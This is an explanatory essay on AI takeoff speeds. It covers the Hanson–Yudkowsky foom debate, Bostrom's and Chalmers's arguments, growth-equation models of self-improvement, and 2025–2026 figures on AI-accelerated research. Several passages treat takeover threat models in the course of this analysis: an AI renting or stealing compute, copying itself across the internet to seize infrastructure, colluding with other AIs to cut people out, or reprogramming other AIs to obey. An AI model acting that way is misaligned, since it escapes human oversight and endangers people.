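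## 2008 to 2014: would one system pull ahead of everyone else?

A rival project beyond the reach of the law is much more dangerous if it can get far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts, most of them from late 2008, in which the two argued about whether one could. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky expected the leap to be fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years, and local, with one AI leaving the rest of the world behind. Most of his critics objected to the speed, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected mainly to the idea that one system would make the leap alone.

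Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the best versions to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for the people who build tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had many of the right ideas years before anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

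### Why one AI might race ahead

Yudkowsky's main answer was that Engelbart's tools never changed Engelbart's brain. Suppose you have $100 in bonds that pay 10% a year. If you spend the interest, after thirty years you will have received $300 and still own $100 in bonds. If you reinvest it, you will own about $1,745 in bonds. Human knowledge already grows somewhat like reinvested interest, since science helps people do more science, but the brains doing the work have stayed about the same for ten thousand years. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could immediately use it to design the next improvement.

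He thought that this kind of feedback would either die out or explode. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once, by perhaps 50%, and then has nothing left to improve. Growth would be gradual only if diminishing returns cancelled the feedback almost exactly, which he called flying through the "soft-takeoff keyhole". Hanson replied that dozens of things in an economy speed one another up, but that the result is usually still steady exponential growth. He said that a model that includes only two of them, and leaves out everything that slows them down, can easily predict infinite growth.

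Yudkowsky had three other reasons to expect a leap:

- *Hardware that already exists*. Imagine an AI that needs fifty years to make the changes it has planned. It rents or steals 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if it works only ten times faster as a result, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware. The brains of our ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.
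- *Insight*. Some discoveries, such as calculus, make a whole range of problems easier. He expected the largest jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as the people who write the textbooks.
- *The step from chimpanzee to human*. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the two species share about 95% of their DNA, but four chimpanzees together cannot do what one person can. A few last changes to a mind's design might therefore make an enormous difference.

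He said that the chimpanzee comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because many separate changes could have accumulated over the millions of years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. People also owe much of their advantage to language, which lets them share what they discover, so the example also partly supports Hanson.

### Why improvements might spread

Hanson compared three major accelerations in the growth of human population and wealth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. The first humans left the other apes far behind, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed this mainly to know-how leaking to competitors. A farmer can copy a neighbour's crops, and a factory owner can hire a rival's engineer. Shared standards also help, because a stolen design is more useful if it fits the machines you already have.

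Yudkowsky thought that AIs would leak much less. If two AIs with different designs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and neither can simply load the other's. He pointed out that AI researchers in 2008 shared databases but hardly ever shared what their programs had learned from them. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in a wide variety of styles and then converge, leaving people who use unusual standards on the margins. He also thought that an AI's abilities would depend less on its basic design than on the detailed knowledge it accumulates. In a later post he compared a mind to New York, whose land is worth trillions of dollars although nobody has a deep theory of why the city works. He expected that building a better mind, like building a better city, would require getting many details right.

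By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards him. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* notes that chess programs improved faster once their authors shared the code, and says that a distributed takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". Yudkowsky attributes China's faster growth than Australia's, about 8% a year compared with 3%, largely to China's ability to cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not catch up with our ancestors this way, he argues, because useful genes did not pass between the species.

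Hanson's guess about standards has held up better. Most leading language models use variants of one design, the transformer, and learn from huge amounts of human writing. But a company can keep its trained model and its best methods secret, and we can't infer from a common design how long those secrets last.

### What each would have counted as evidence

Yudkowsky named several things that should not happen if he was right:

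- An AI improves itself from a low level to that of a very smart human, and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI to human level and beyond, and it goes on improving smoothly without ever understanding itself well enough to take off.
- Many specialised AIs, none of them better than a person at everything, trade knowledge and skills, and grow together with the world economy.

He added that if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability, that alone would count against him to some degree. The second item needs a time limit to be a fair test, because anyone watching a smooth rise can say the threshold is still ahead.

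Hanson wanted evidence of many powerful insights into the design of minds, close enough together that each would help find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times. He thought this was far too little, because a system able to take over the world would have to outmatch nearly ten billion people. That would take about 33 doublings from the level of one person, and he assumed the AI would start well below that level. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had mostly seen rearrangements of a few old ideas. Yudkowsky replied that scientists waste so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting the visible flaws in human thought would speed up the mental part of their work at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that people can see a flaw in something they have no idea how to build, such as a car whose bumper is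 too heavy.

Hanson also proposed a historical test of Yudkowsky's claim that the biggest changes come from improving the process that does the designing. If the claim was right, growth should have sped up most with human culture, writing and science. But the arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar amounts. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into the theory. Hanson then asked why a future change of this kind should cause an acceleration if earlier ones had not caused those of the past. Some months later Yudkowsky objected that growth was the wrong thing to measure. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy may leave fewer wolves alive, because the supply of rabbits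 is limited.

Hanson's question is still hard to answer, because Yudkowsky's forecast was about power over the real world, which should be visible in what a system can produce. But the matter can't be settled from history alone, since nothing before AI could redesign its own way of thinking.

### Chalmers's premises and obstacles

The philosopher's version of the argument needs much less speed. Chalmers sets it out in 2010 as follows:

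1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any human ("AI+") within decades after that.
3. If there is AI+, then within further decades there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse ("AI++").
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only if nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers supports the first by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster. The second depends on the method used to create the AI. Programmers can usually improve a program, but if they copied a human brain into a computer, copying it more accurately would not make it cleverer.

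The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. This does not have to hold forever, since 49 generations of 10% gains would produce a hundredfold increase. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because fairly small differences in ability, such as those between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. But this example compares two designers at a single step, and the thesis requires gains to continue through a long series of designers.

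The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's case against the singularity cites evidence that exponential growth in hardware may not bring equally fast growth in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, while performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction improved only linearly as hardware grew exponentially. How much this weakens Chalmers's argument depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. On the usual chess rating scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, and says that the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

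He lists three kinds of obstacle:

- *Structural*: intelligence may have a ceiling near the human level, people may be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- *Correlation*: an AI may get better and better at programming without getting better at science, war or making peace.
- *Manifestation*: people or machines may be able to continue but not do so, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to prevent it.

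Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation or active prevention was most likely to stop the process. Cadets and staff he asked at the West Point military academy agreed that the American government would not try to prevent it, because a foreign power might then get there first. He also considered an AI+ that badly wants to create something greater. It may well succeed if it is the first AI+, but if others already exist, they may be able to control it.

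### How much each improvement yields

The 2013 paper treats the feedback as a return on investment. An AI invests thought in improving itself, and the question is how much more thought it gets back. Yudkowsky borrows the letter k from nuclear physics for this return. Suppose an AI starts with 100 improvements, and each leads on average to k more in the next round:

- *Fizzle* (k = 0.5): the next rounds bring 50 improvements, then 25, and the total never passes 200.
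- *Combustion* (k = 1.01): the next rounds bring 101, then 102, and it takes about seventy rounds for the number to double.
- *Explosion* (k = 2): the next rounds bring 200, then 400, and the tenth brings more than 100,000.

The length of a round matters as much as k. Seventy rounds take nearly six years if each lasts a month, and about three days if each lasts an hour. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory will have long rounds, but one that can rewrite its software or rent more servers gets some of its returns almost at once. Yudkowsky thought these quick returns might be enough for it to reach superintelligence.

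The best argument for a fizzle is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step. If a million units of work produced six units of improvement (the base-ten logarithm of a million), adding those six units to the work would raise the next result only to about 6.000003. Yudkowsky counters that evolution did not need ten times as long for each new step towards the human brain. He admits that natural selection for intelligence probably grew stronger along the way, which makes the brain look easier to improve than it was. He calls the size of k an open problem and asks both sides to write down their growth curves so that historical evidence can rule some of them out.

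### Bostrom's equation and the length of a lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the same problem into one line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. With 10 units of effort and a recalcitrance of 5, intelligence rises by 2 units a month. If the AI takes over the design work and the effort doubles to 20, the rate doubles to 4, or stays at 2 if recalcitrance has also doubled. Bostrom called the point at which the AI itself supplies most of the effort the "crossover".

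He divided takeoffs into three classes:

| Class | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Set up new institutions and correct mistakes |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond, mostly with plans and institutions they already have |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Very little beyond what they prepared in advance |

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level for several reasons. A system might lack only one key insight and improve sharply once somebody supplied it. One that learned to read with understanding could absorb whole libraries. A project could also move a successful program onto many more computers. The gap between a slow-witted person and Einstein may be a small part of the full scale of intelligence, even though it looks large to us, and an AI could cross it without pausing. He concluded that a takeoff, if it came,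 would probably be explosive.

The equation alone doesn't establish this, because nobody had measured recalcitrance, and almost any history fits the equation if you choose a value for recalcitrance afterwards. Thorstad argues that neither Bostrom nor Chalmers overcomes the case for doubting such rapid growth.

Bostrom's comparison of takeoffs with earlier technology races is more relevant to whether one system would be alone. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the Americans launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. If a takeoff lasts three days, a project four months behind won't have started its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If it lasts ten years, the two takeoffs overlap for nearly all of that time. How far behind the follower is then depends on how quickly both systems improve. If both double in ability every month, a four-month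 lead keeps the leader sixteen times as capable, and if the doubling time keeps shrinking, the ratio grows.

Yudkowsky thought one system could win without a hard takeoff, even if its rise took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

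### Rivals as a check

Several writers expected neither a sudden leap in AI ability nor a single winner. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) collects their arguments. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of technology, argued that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more and more fields, so a small group can't easily get ahead in all of them. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI working alone would have to outpace a world economy of seven billion people, and would do better to specialise and sell its services. Hall's argument is strong against the idea that an AI could pull ahead while making everything for itself, but weaker if the AI buys what it needs and keeps only its best ideas secret. The essay also notes that an AI of merely human ability might seize vital infrastructure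 by copying itself across the internet, without any rapid self-improvement.

If one system does pull ahead, nobody else is both fast enough to notice when it wrongs a person and strong enough to intervene. If there were several comparable systems, a second AI might read a million transactions as quickly as the first makes them, and its owners might have the power to stop a fraud. The outcome would also depend less on any one design. With a single winner, people would get everything or nothing, but Yudkowsky observes that if one AI in a million cared about people and kept its share, a millionth of the universe would go to things people value, which is still an enormous amount.

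But the second AI must have some reason to act for the person. Yudkowsky expected that AIs that didn't care about people would easily agree among themselves to cut people out, while Hanson thought this would endanger the laws and property rights that the AIs also relied on. A shared takeoff might also be too fast for people to follow. Hanson thought the world economy might come to grow a hundred to a thousand times faster. If it now doubles every sixteen years, it would then double every six days to two months. Even at the slower rate, it would be 64 times larger after a year.

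The Center on Long-Term Risk essay accepts that people would eventually fall behind even in a soft takeoff, and would have to hand power to AIs they trusted or to faster copies of human minds. It suggests that several comparable systems might then keep a balance of power, "at least for a while". But an AI in charge of other AIs could reprogram them to want to obey, whereas a king has to worry that his guards will turn on him. Once one system had enough control over the others, probably only an outside attack would dislodge it.

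## 2018 to 2026: models of how fast self-improvement could go

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in a way that anyone could check against economic statistics. As quoted by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, his definition requires world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling would come without the four-year doubling as a warning. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled over some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and probably between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, periods for which any estimate of output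 is very rough.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff, mainly because people can usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and a worse version of human-level AI would already change the economy. He thought nuclear weapons were the biggest exception. For the same reason, he expected somebody to build an AI that improves itself slowly before anyone builds one that does so quickly. He answered Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas AI developers try to make each system useful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

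The definition specifies the order of events but doesn't limit how fast the economy can grow afterwards. It could double over four years and then double again in a week. Output may also lag behind ability, because companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so an AI could become able to overpower people before output grew much. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would probably give people time to see AI transforming the economy, but they might still be unable to keep up after that.

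### Research spread over many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could improve AI without the single opaque, self-rewriting agent that much of the debate had wrongly pictured. AI research is a collection of fairly separate tasks, such as designing training methods, writing benchmarks and laying out chips, and none of them needs an all-round mind. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these, and progress will speed up without any system changing itself. Developers would use the results to build services. A translation service, for example, might need to know a great deal about the world, but not how to build AI.

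In this picture people can learn a good deal about a system even if they can't read its components. They know who built each part, how much computing power it has, which other parts it can communicate with and whether it can change. Drexler also distinguishes three things that people might do in automated research:

- *Participation*: they do some of the work themselves, which can slow everything down.
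- *Guidance*: they set objectives and assess the results.
- *Monitoring*: they watch where information and computing power go, and what the finished components can do, so that they can intervene.

People can guide and monitor AI research from outside the fast research loop without slowing it. Drexler concludes that basic AI research could run as fast as machines allow without people giving up oversight.

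The inspector still has to understand the cars. If the loop completes a thousand rounds between inspections, she sees only the thousandth version, and her tests may have been designed for the first. Drexler's argument also treats basic research as harmless until somebody builds an application from it, which is true only if the research systems can't affect anything outside the laboratory. He thought general-purpose agents would add little, but agents now do much of the work he had in mind. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes them writing code, proposing experiments and analysing the results. Burtsev nevertheless agrees with Drexler that self-improvement is best understood as a property of the whole research system, including its people and computers.

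The services model makes a takeoff easier to watch but not slower. Drexler himself writes that the pace of automated development would have "no obvious limits".

### The growth equation

To estimate the pace, researchers borrowed an equation that the economist Charles Jones had published in 1995 to describe how research turns into better technology:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the symbols mean the following:

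- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful AI work a given amount of computing yields. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ* (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%.
- *β* (beta), which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, doubling A would double the rate of progress. If β is 0.3, it raises the rate by only 62%.

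If the number of researchers stays the same, the level of technology, A, grows by a smaller percentage each year. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers had grown too.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour depends on how much computing power there is, C, and how efficiently the software uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

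dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If nobody adds any chips, C is fixed, and δC^λ is a constant that we can call k. The equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Better software now supplies more researchers, who improve the software further. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, so r is above 1 and growth keeps accelerating. When λ is 0.5, r is 1.2 if β is 0.3, and 0.8 if β is 0.7.

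Small differences in r eventually matter enormously. The table starts from A = 1 and sets k at 1 per year:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

When r is 1.2, the curve rises toward infinity as it nears year five. But after one year, the three columns differ too little to distinguish with a rough measurement.

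Even on the fastest of these curves, progress moves at speeds people would recognise for most of the time. At r = 1.2, the first thousandfold gain takes 3.7 years, the next takes eleven months, and the one after that takes twelve weeks. The fifth is the first to take less than a week, and when it begins the software would already be a trillion times as efficient as at the start. A larger k shortens all these times in proportion. If k were 12 per year instead of 1, the first thousandfold gain would take less than four months and the fourth would take two days. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but k is just as important for whether it takes days or years.

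The equation also leaves out one thing people fear, a single mind far beyond human understanding. The variable A measures efficiency, so a rising A means more AI labour from the same chips, but a billion competent researchers might not add up to such a mind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since some of those researchers could work on making AI more intelligent rather than more efficient.

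### Generation time

Ord's paper, from August 2026, explains why an asymptote is harder to reach than the equation implies. It begins by replacing kA^r with any function of A, written f(A). The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the sum is finite, the curve has an asymptote. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It also requires f(A) to stay above zero, so that growth never stops on the way. With k still at 1 per year, three cases show how it works:

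- *f(A) = A*: every doubling takes 8.3 months. Growth is exponential and has no asymptote.
- *f(A) = A²*: starting from A = 1, the doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. All of them together fit into one year, so there is an asymptote.
- *f(A) = A log A*: starting from A = 2, the doublings take 8.3 months, 4.9 months, 3.5 months and so on. They go on getting shorter, but their total has no limit, so A never reaches infinity.

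Growth of the A log A kind is faster than any exponential, and the equation with a fixed r cannot produce it. It could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. The hundredth doubling in that example would begin about four and a half years after the start and take less than four days, so a process without an asymptote could still produce a hard takeoff.

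A larger flaw in the continuous equation is its assumption that every gain immediately speeds up further improvement. Real AI systems have to run experiments, train a successor and check that it works. Ord therefore lets A rise in steps and tracks how long each round takes, which is the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit before it. This requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough. For example, if the first round takes 12 months and round n takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds keep getting shorter, but together they still take infinitely long. If the rounds shorten fast enough, adding even the same small amount each time produces an asymptote.

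In a series like Solomonoff's, each round doubles A and takes half as long as the one before. If the first round takes 6 months, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. But if no round can take less than a month, perhaps because training takes that long, the fourth round ends after eleven and a half months, when A is 16. A then doubles every month, so growth is exponential again, although A still rises about 4,000-fold each year.

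Burtsev reaches a similar limit with a different model. He defines a reproduction number, which compares how much each gain in AI helps further research with how much harder the research has become. Like the k that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics, it has to be above 1 for small gains to lead to larger ones. This can happen only once per development cycle, so with a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small gain can at best double every six months. Companies could speed up research by adding chips or staff, but they couldn't exceed that limit without shortening the cycle.

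His model also bears on whether one system would pull ahead of the rest. If two companies' own improvements each have a reproduction number of 0.7, neither company could sustain an explosion alone. But if each also gains 0.5 from the other's discoveries, the number for the pair is 1.2, and they could sustain one together. This shared explosion is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

AI research contains many loops of different lengths, so it is hard to say how short a round could become. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and breaks up its tasks, in seconds. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Ord thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while machines took over from people, become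 a fast exponential once rounds could get no shorter, and later level off.

He also warns that early data could not confirm an explosion. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and then 30% seem to be heading for an asymptote, but if they kept rising in that pattern, growth would never reach one. Slow growth now could also give way to much faster growth later. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which an overseer could check without knowing how the models work.

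### Estimates of r

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the first detailed case that r is above 1 on fixed hardware. Their paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast the number of human researchers was growing. In the growth equation, the ratio of these two rates settles at λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. They found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. If so, AI that fully automated research could set off an intelligence explosion without any new chips.

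Counting only researchers makes the ratio look higher, because AI companies were also buying more chips for their experiments. If efficiency triples each year while staff doubles, the ratio is about 1.6. But if staff accounts for only one-third of the research budget and the other two-thirds goes to chips, which grow 3.3-fold a year, total effort grows almost as fast as efficiency and the ratio falls to about 1.07.

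Estimates of efficiency differ even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several from other researchers, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models, counting only the main training stage, to tenfold a year for all software combined. If research effort triples every year, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. The available evidence is therefore consistent with self-improvement that either fizzles out or accelerates sharply.

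Cunningham and colleagues then work out how much better AI would have to make research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The calculation goes like this:

1. One more point on the index takes roughly 15% more efficient software.
2. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 15% more effort eventually yields about 15% more efficiency.
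3. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next one.

For comparison, they use a reported fourfold speed-up among Anthropic's engineers over a period in which the company's best models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up. The authors think even fourfold is very likely too high.

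The conclusion depends heavily on the second step. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as the highest estimate implies, and effort only threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and their figures are better evidence that it hadn't started by early 2026 than that it won't start.

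### Whether scarce chips would stop the loop

Researchers need chips to test AI ideas, but the simple equation assumes that adding AI researchers can always speed up progress on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other research. If a laboratory replaced a thousand people with a million AIs, most of the AIs might have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

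How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, a million researchers might choose their experiments so well that they need only a few. Otherwise, extra researchers soon add almost nothing, and r falls as their number grows. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer the question in 2025 by looking at how AI companies' use of staff and chips changed with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. They suggest a better but expensive test, which is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper version would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

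Forethought accepts that fixed computing power and long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion, but doubts that they would stop it. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training in the past. If an improvement lets researchers run ten experiments on the chips that used to run one, it eases the shortage of computing power, and if it also shortens training, the next round of improvement comes sooner. This works only as long as researchers can use small experiments to predict what happens in large models.

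Some evidence suggests that the gains from better algorithms may depend on computing power. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that much of the progress in algorithms has helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, ability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 lifts ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless computing power also increases. But companies may have developed algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

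An explosion might also stall because AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing. If AI reduces one step to almost nothing, the total falls from 100 to about 50, so overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, with rapid progress until the steps that haven't improved limit it. They also think AI may improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work. Chalmers had listed this kind of uneven progress among his obstacles.

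Companies that are short of chips can earn money and buy more, but this takes much longer than rewriting software because it depends on sales, factories and power stations. Local opposition can slow it further. At least twenty American data-centre projects were cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Days, months or years

Most people who think an explosion is likely expect it to take months or longer. Eth and Davidson suggested that the first AI able to automate all of AI research might create dramatically better systems within months on the same chips. In a follow-up the same year, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Even ten years of progress in one year would average only ten days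 of progress per day.

The best-known story of a takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an invented company called OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any person by March 2027. By September the company runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human. The copies improve algorithms only about fifty times as fast as people alone would, because they keep running short of computing power for experiments. Even with this bottleneck, OpenBrain has superintelligence by about December, nine months after it had the superhuman programmer.

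At the end of 2025, several of the authors published a new model that put the full automation of programming a few years later than their original one had, mainly because they now expected smaller gains from AI before that point. The revision affects when a takeoff would begin more than how long it would last. The authors had never been certain of 2027, and Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

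A takeoff that lasts only days needs much shorter rounds than any of these forecasts assume. If every round doubles A, a millionfold gain takes twenty rounds:

| Length of a round | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|
| One day | 20 days |
| One week | 20 weeks |
| One month | 20 months |
| Six months | 10 years |

If each round includes a training run of several weeks, steady doubling cannot produce a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff could happen if an AI could keep improving without retraining from scratch, for example by adjusting its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Ord lists this among the possible loops, but nobody has shown that such a loop could continue for twenty rounds.

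A hard takeoff could also happen in a single step. The table assumes that each round doubles A, but if each multiplied it by a hundred, three rounds would be enough. A new model's abilities become available all at once, when its training ends. If one three-month round turned a roughly human-level system into a far superhuman one, its users might switch from one to the other overnight. Ord's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only how A could become infinite, and an AI could be beyond human control without being infinitely capable.

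The size of each step matters to an overseer as well as its duration. With twenty monthly doublings, she could spend a month testing each model while the next was in training, and each would be only twice as efficient as the one before. If the whole rise came in a single three-month round, she would have three months to prepare but no intermediate model to practise on.

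## 2025 and 2026: how much AI has sped up AI research

By 2026 the companies that build the leading models had begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two readings of such evidence. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described, and others see people using a new tool.

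The figures measure code output (how much code a laboratory writes and how many experiments it runs), research quality (whether the work answers a question that matters), or capability growth (how fast the resulting models get better). A laboratory could write eight times as much code without having better ideas. Even with better ideas, its models might improve no faster if the remaining problems were harder.

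### More code and more experiments

The most dramatic numbers are for code output. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's own account, *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reports that Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has similar figures. In mid-August, the company's coding agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but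 its supply of chips had grown a great deal too. Running time is an even looser measure, because it includes the hours agents spend on dead ends.

OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these numbers suggest, because the tasks that AI does worst will take up more of people's time. Suppose that writing code is half of a researcher's work, and that AI makes it eight times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so the researcher gets through only about 1.8 times as much work. Technical workers reported roughly similar gains in a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. They estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four, which Cunningham and colleagues thought too high.

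OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI published a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from it that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

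### Whether the research is any good

Well-defined tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing a hypothesis and noticing that an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills by giving an AI agent the research questions from two papers that human teams had finished but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model built for tables of data has met data unlike what it learned from. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, received no hints. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and access to the open web. The teams then graded its papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

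They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to those the human teams had first tried, but dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. In the second project, the agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers whose question it was, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

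The agents did all of the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and never redesigned the study.

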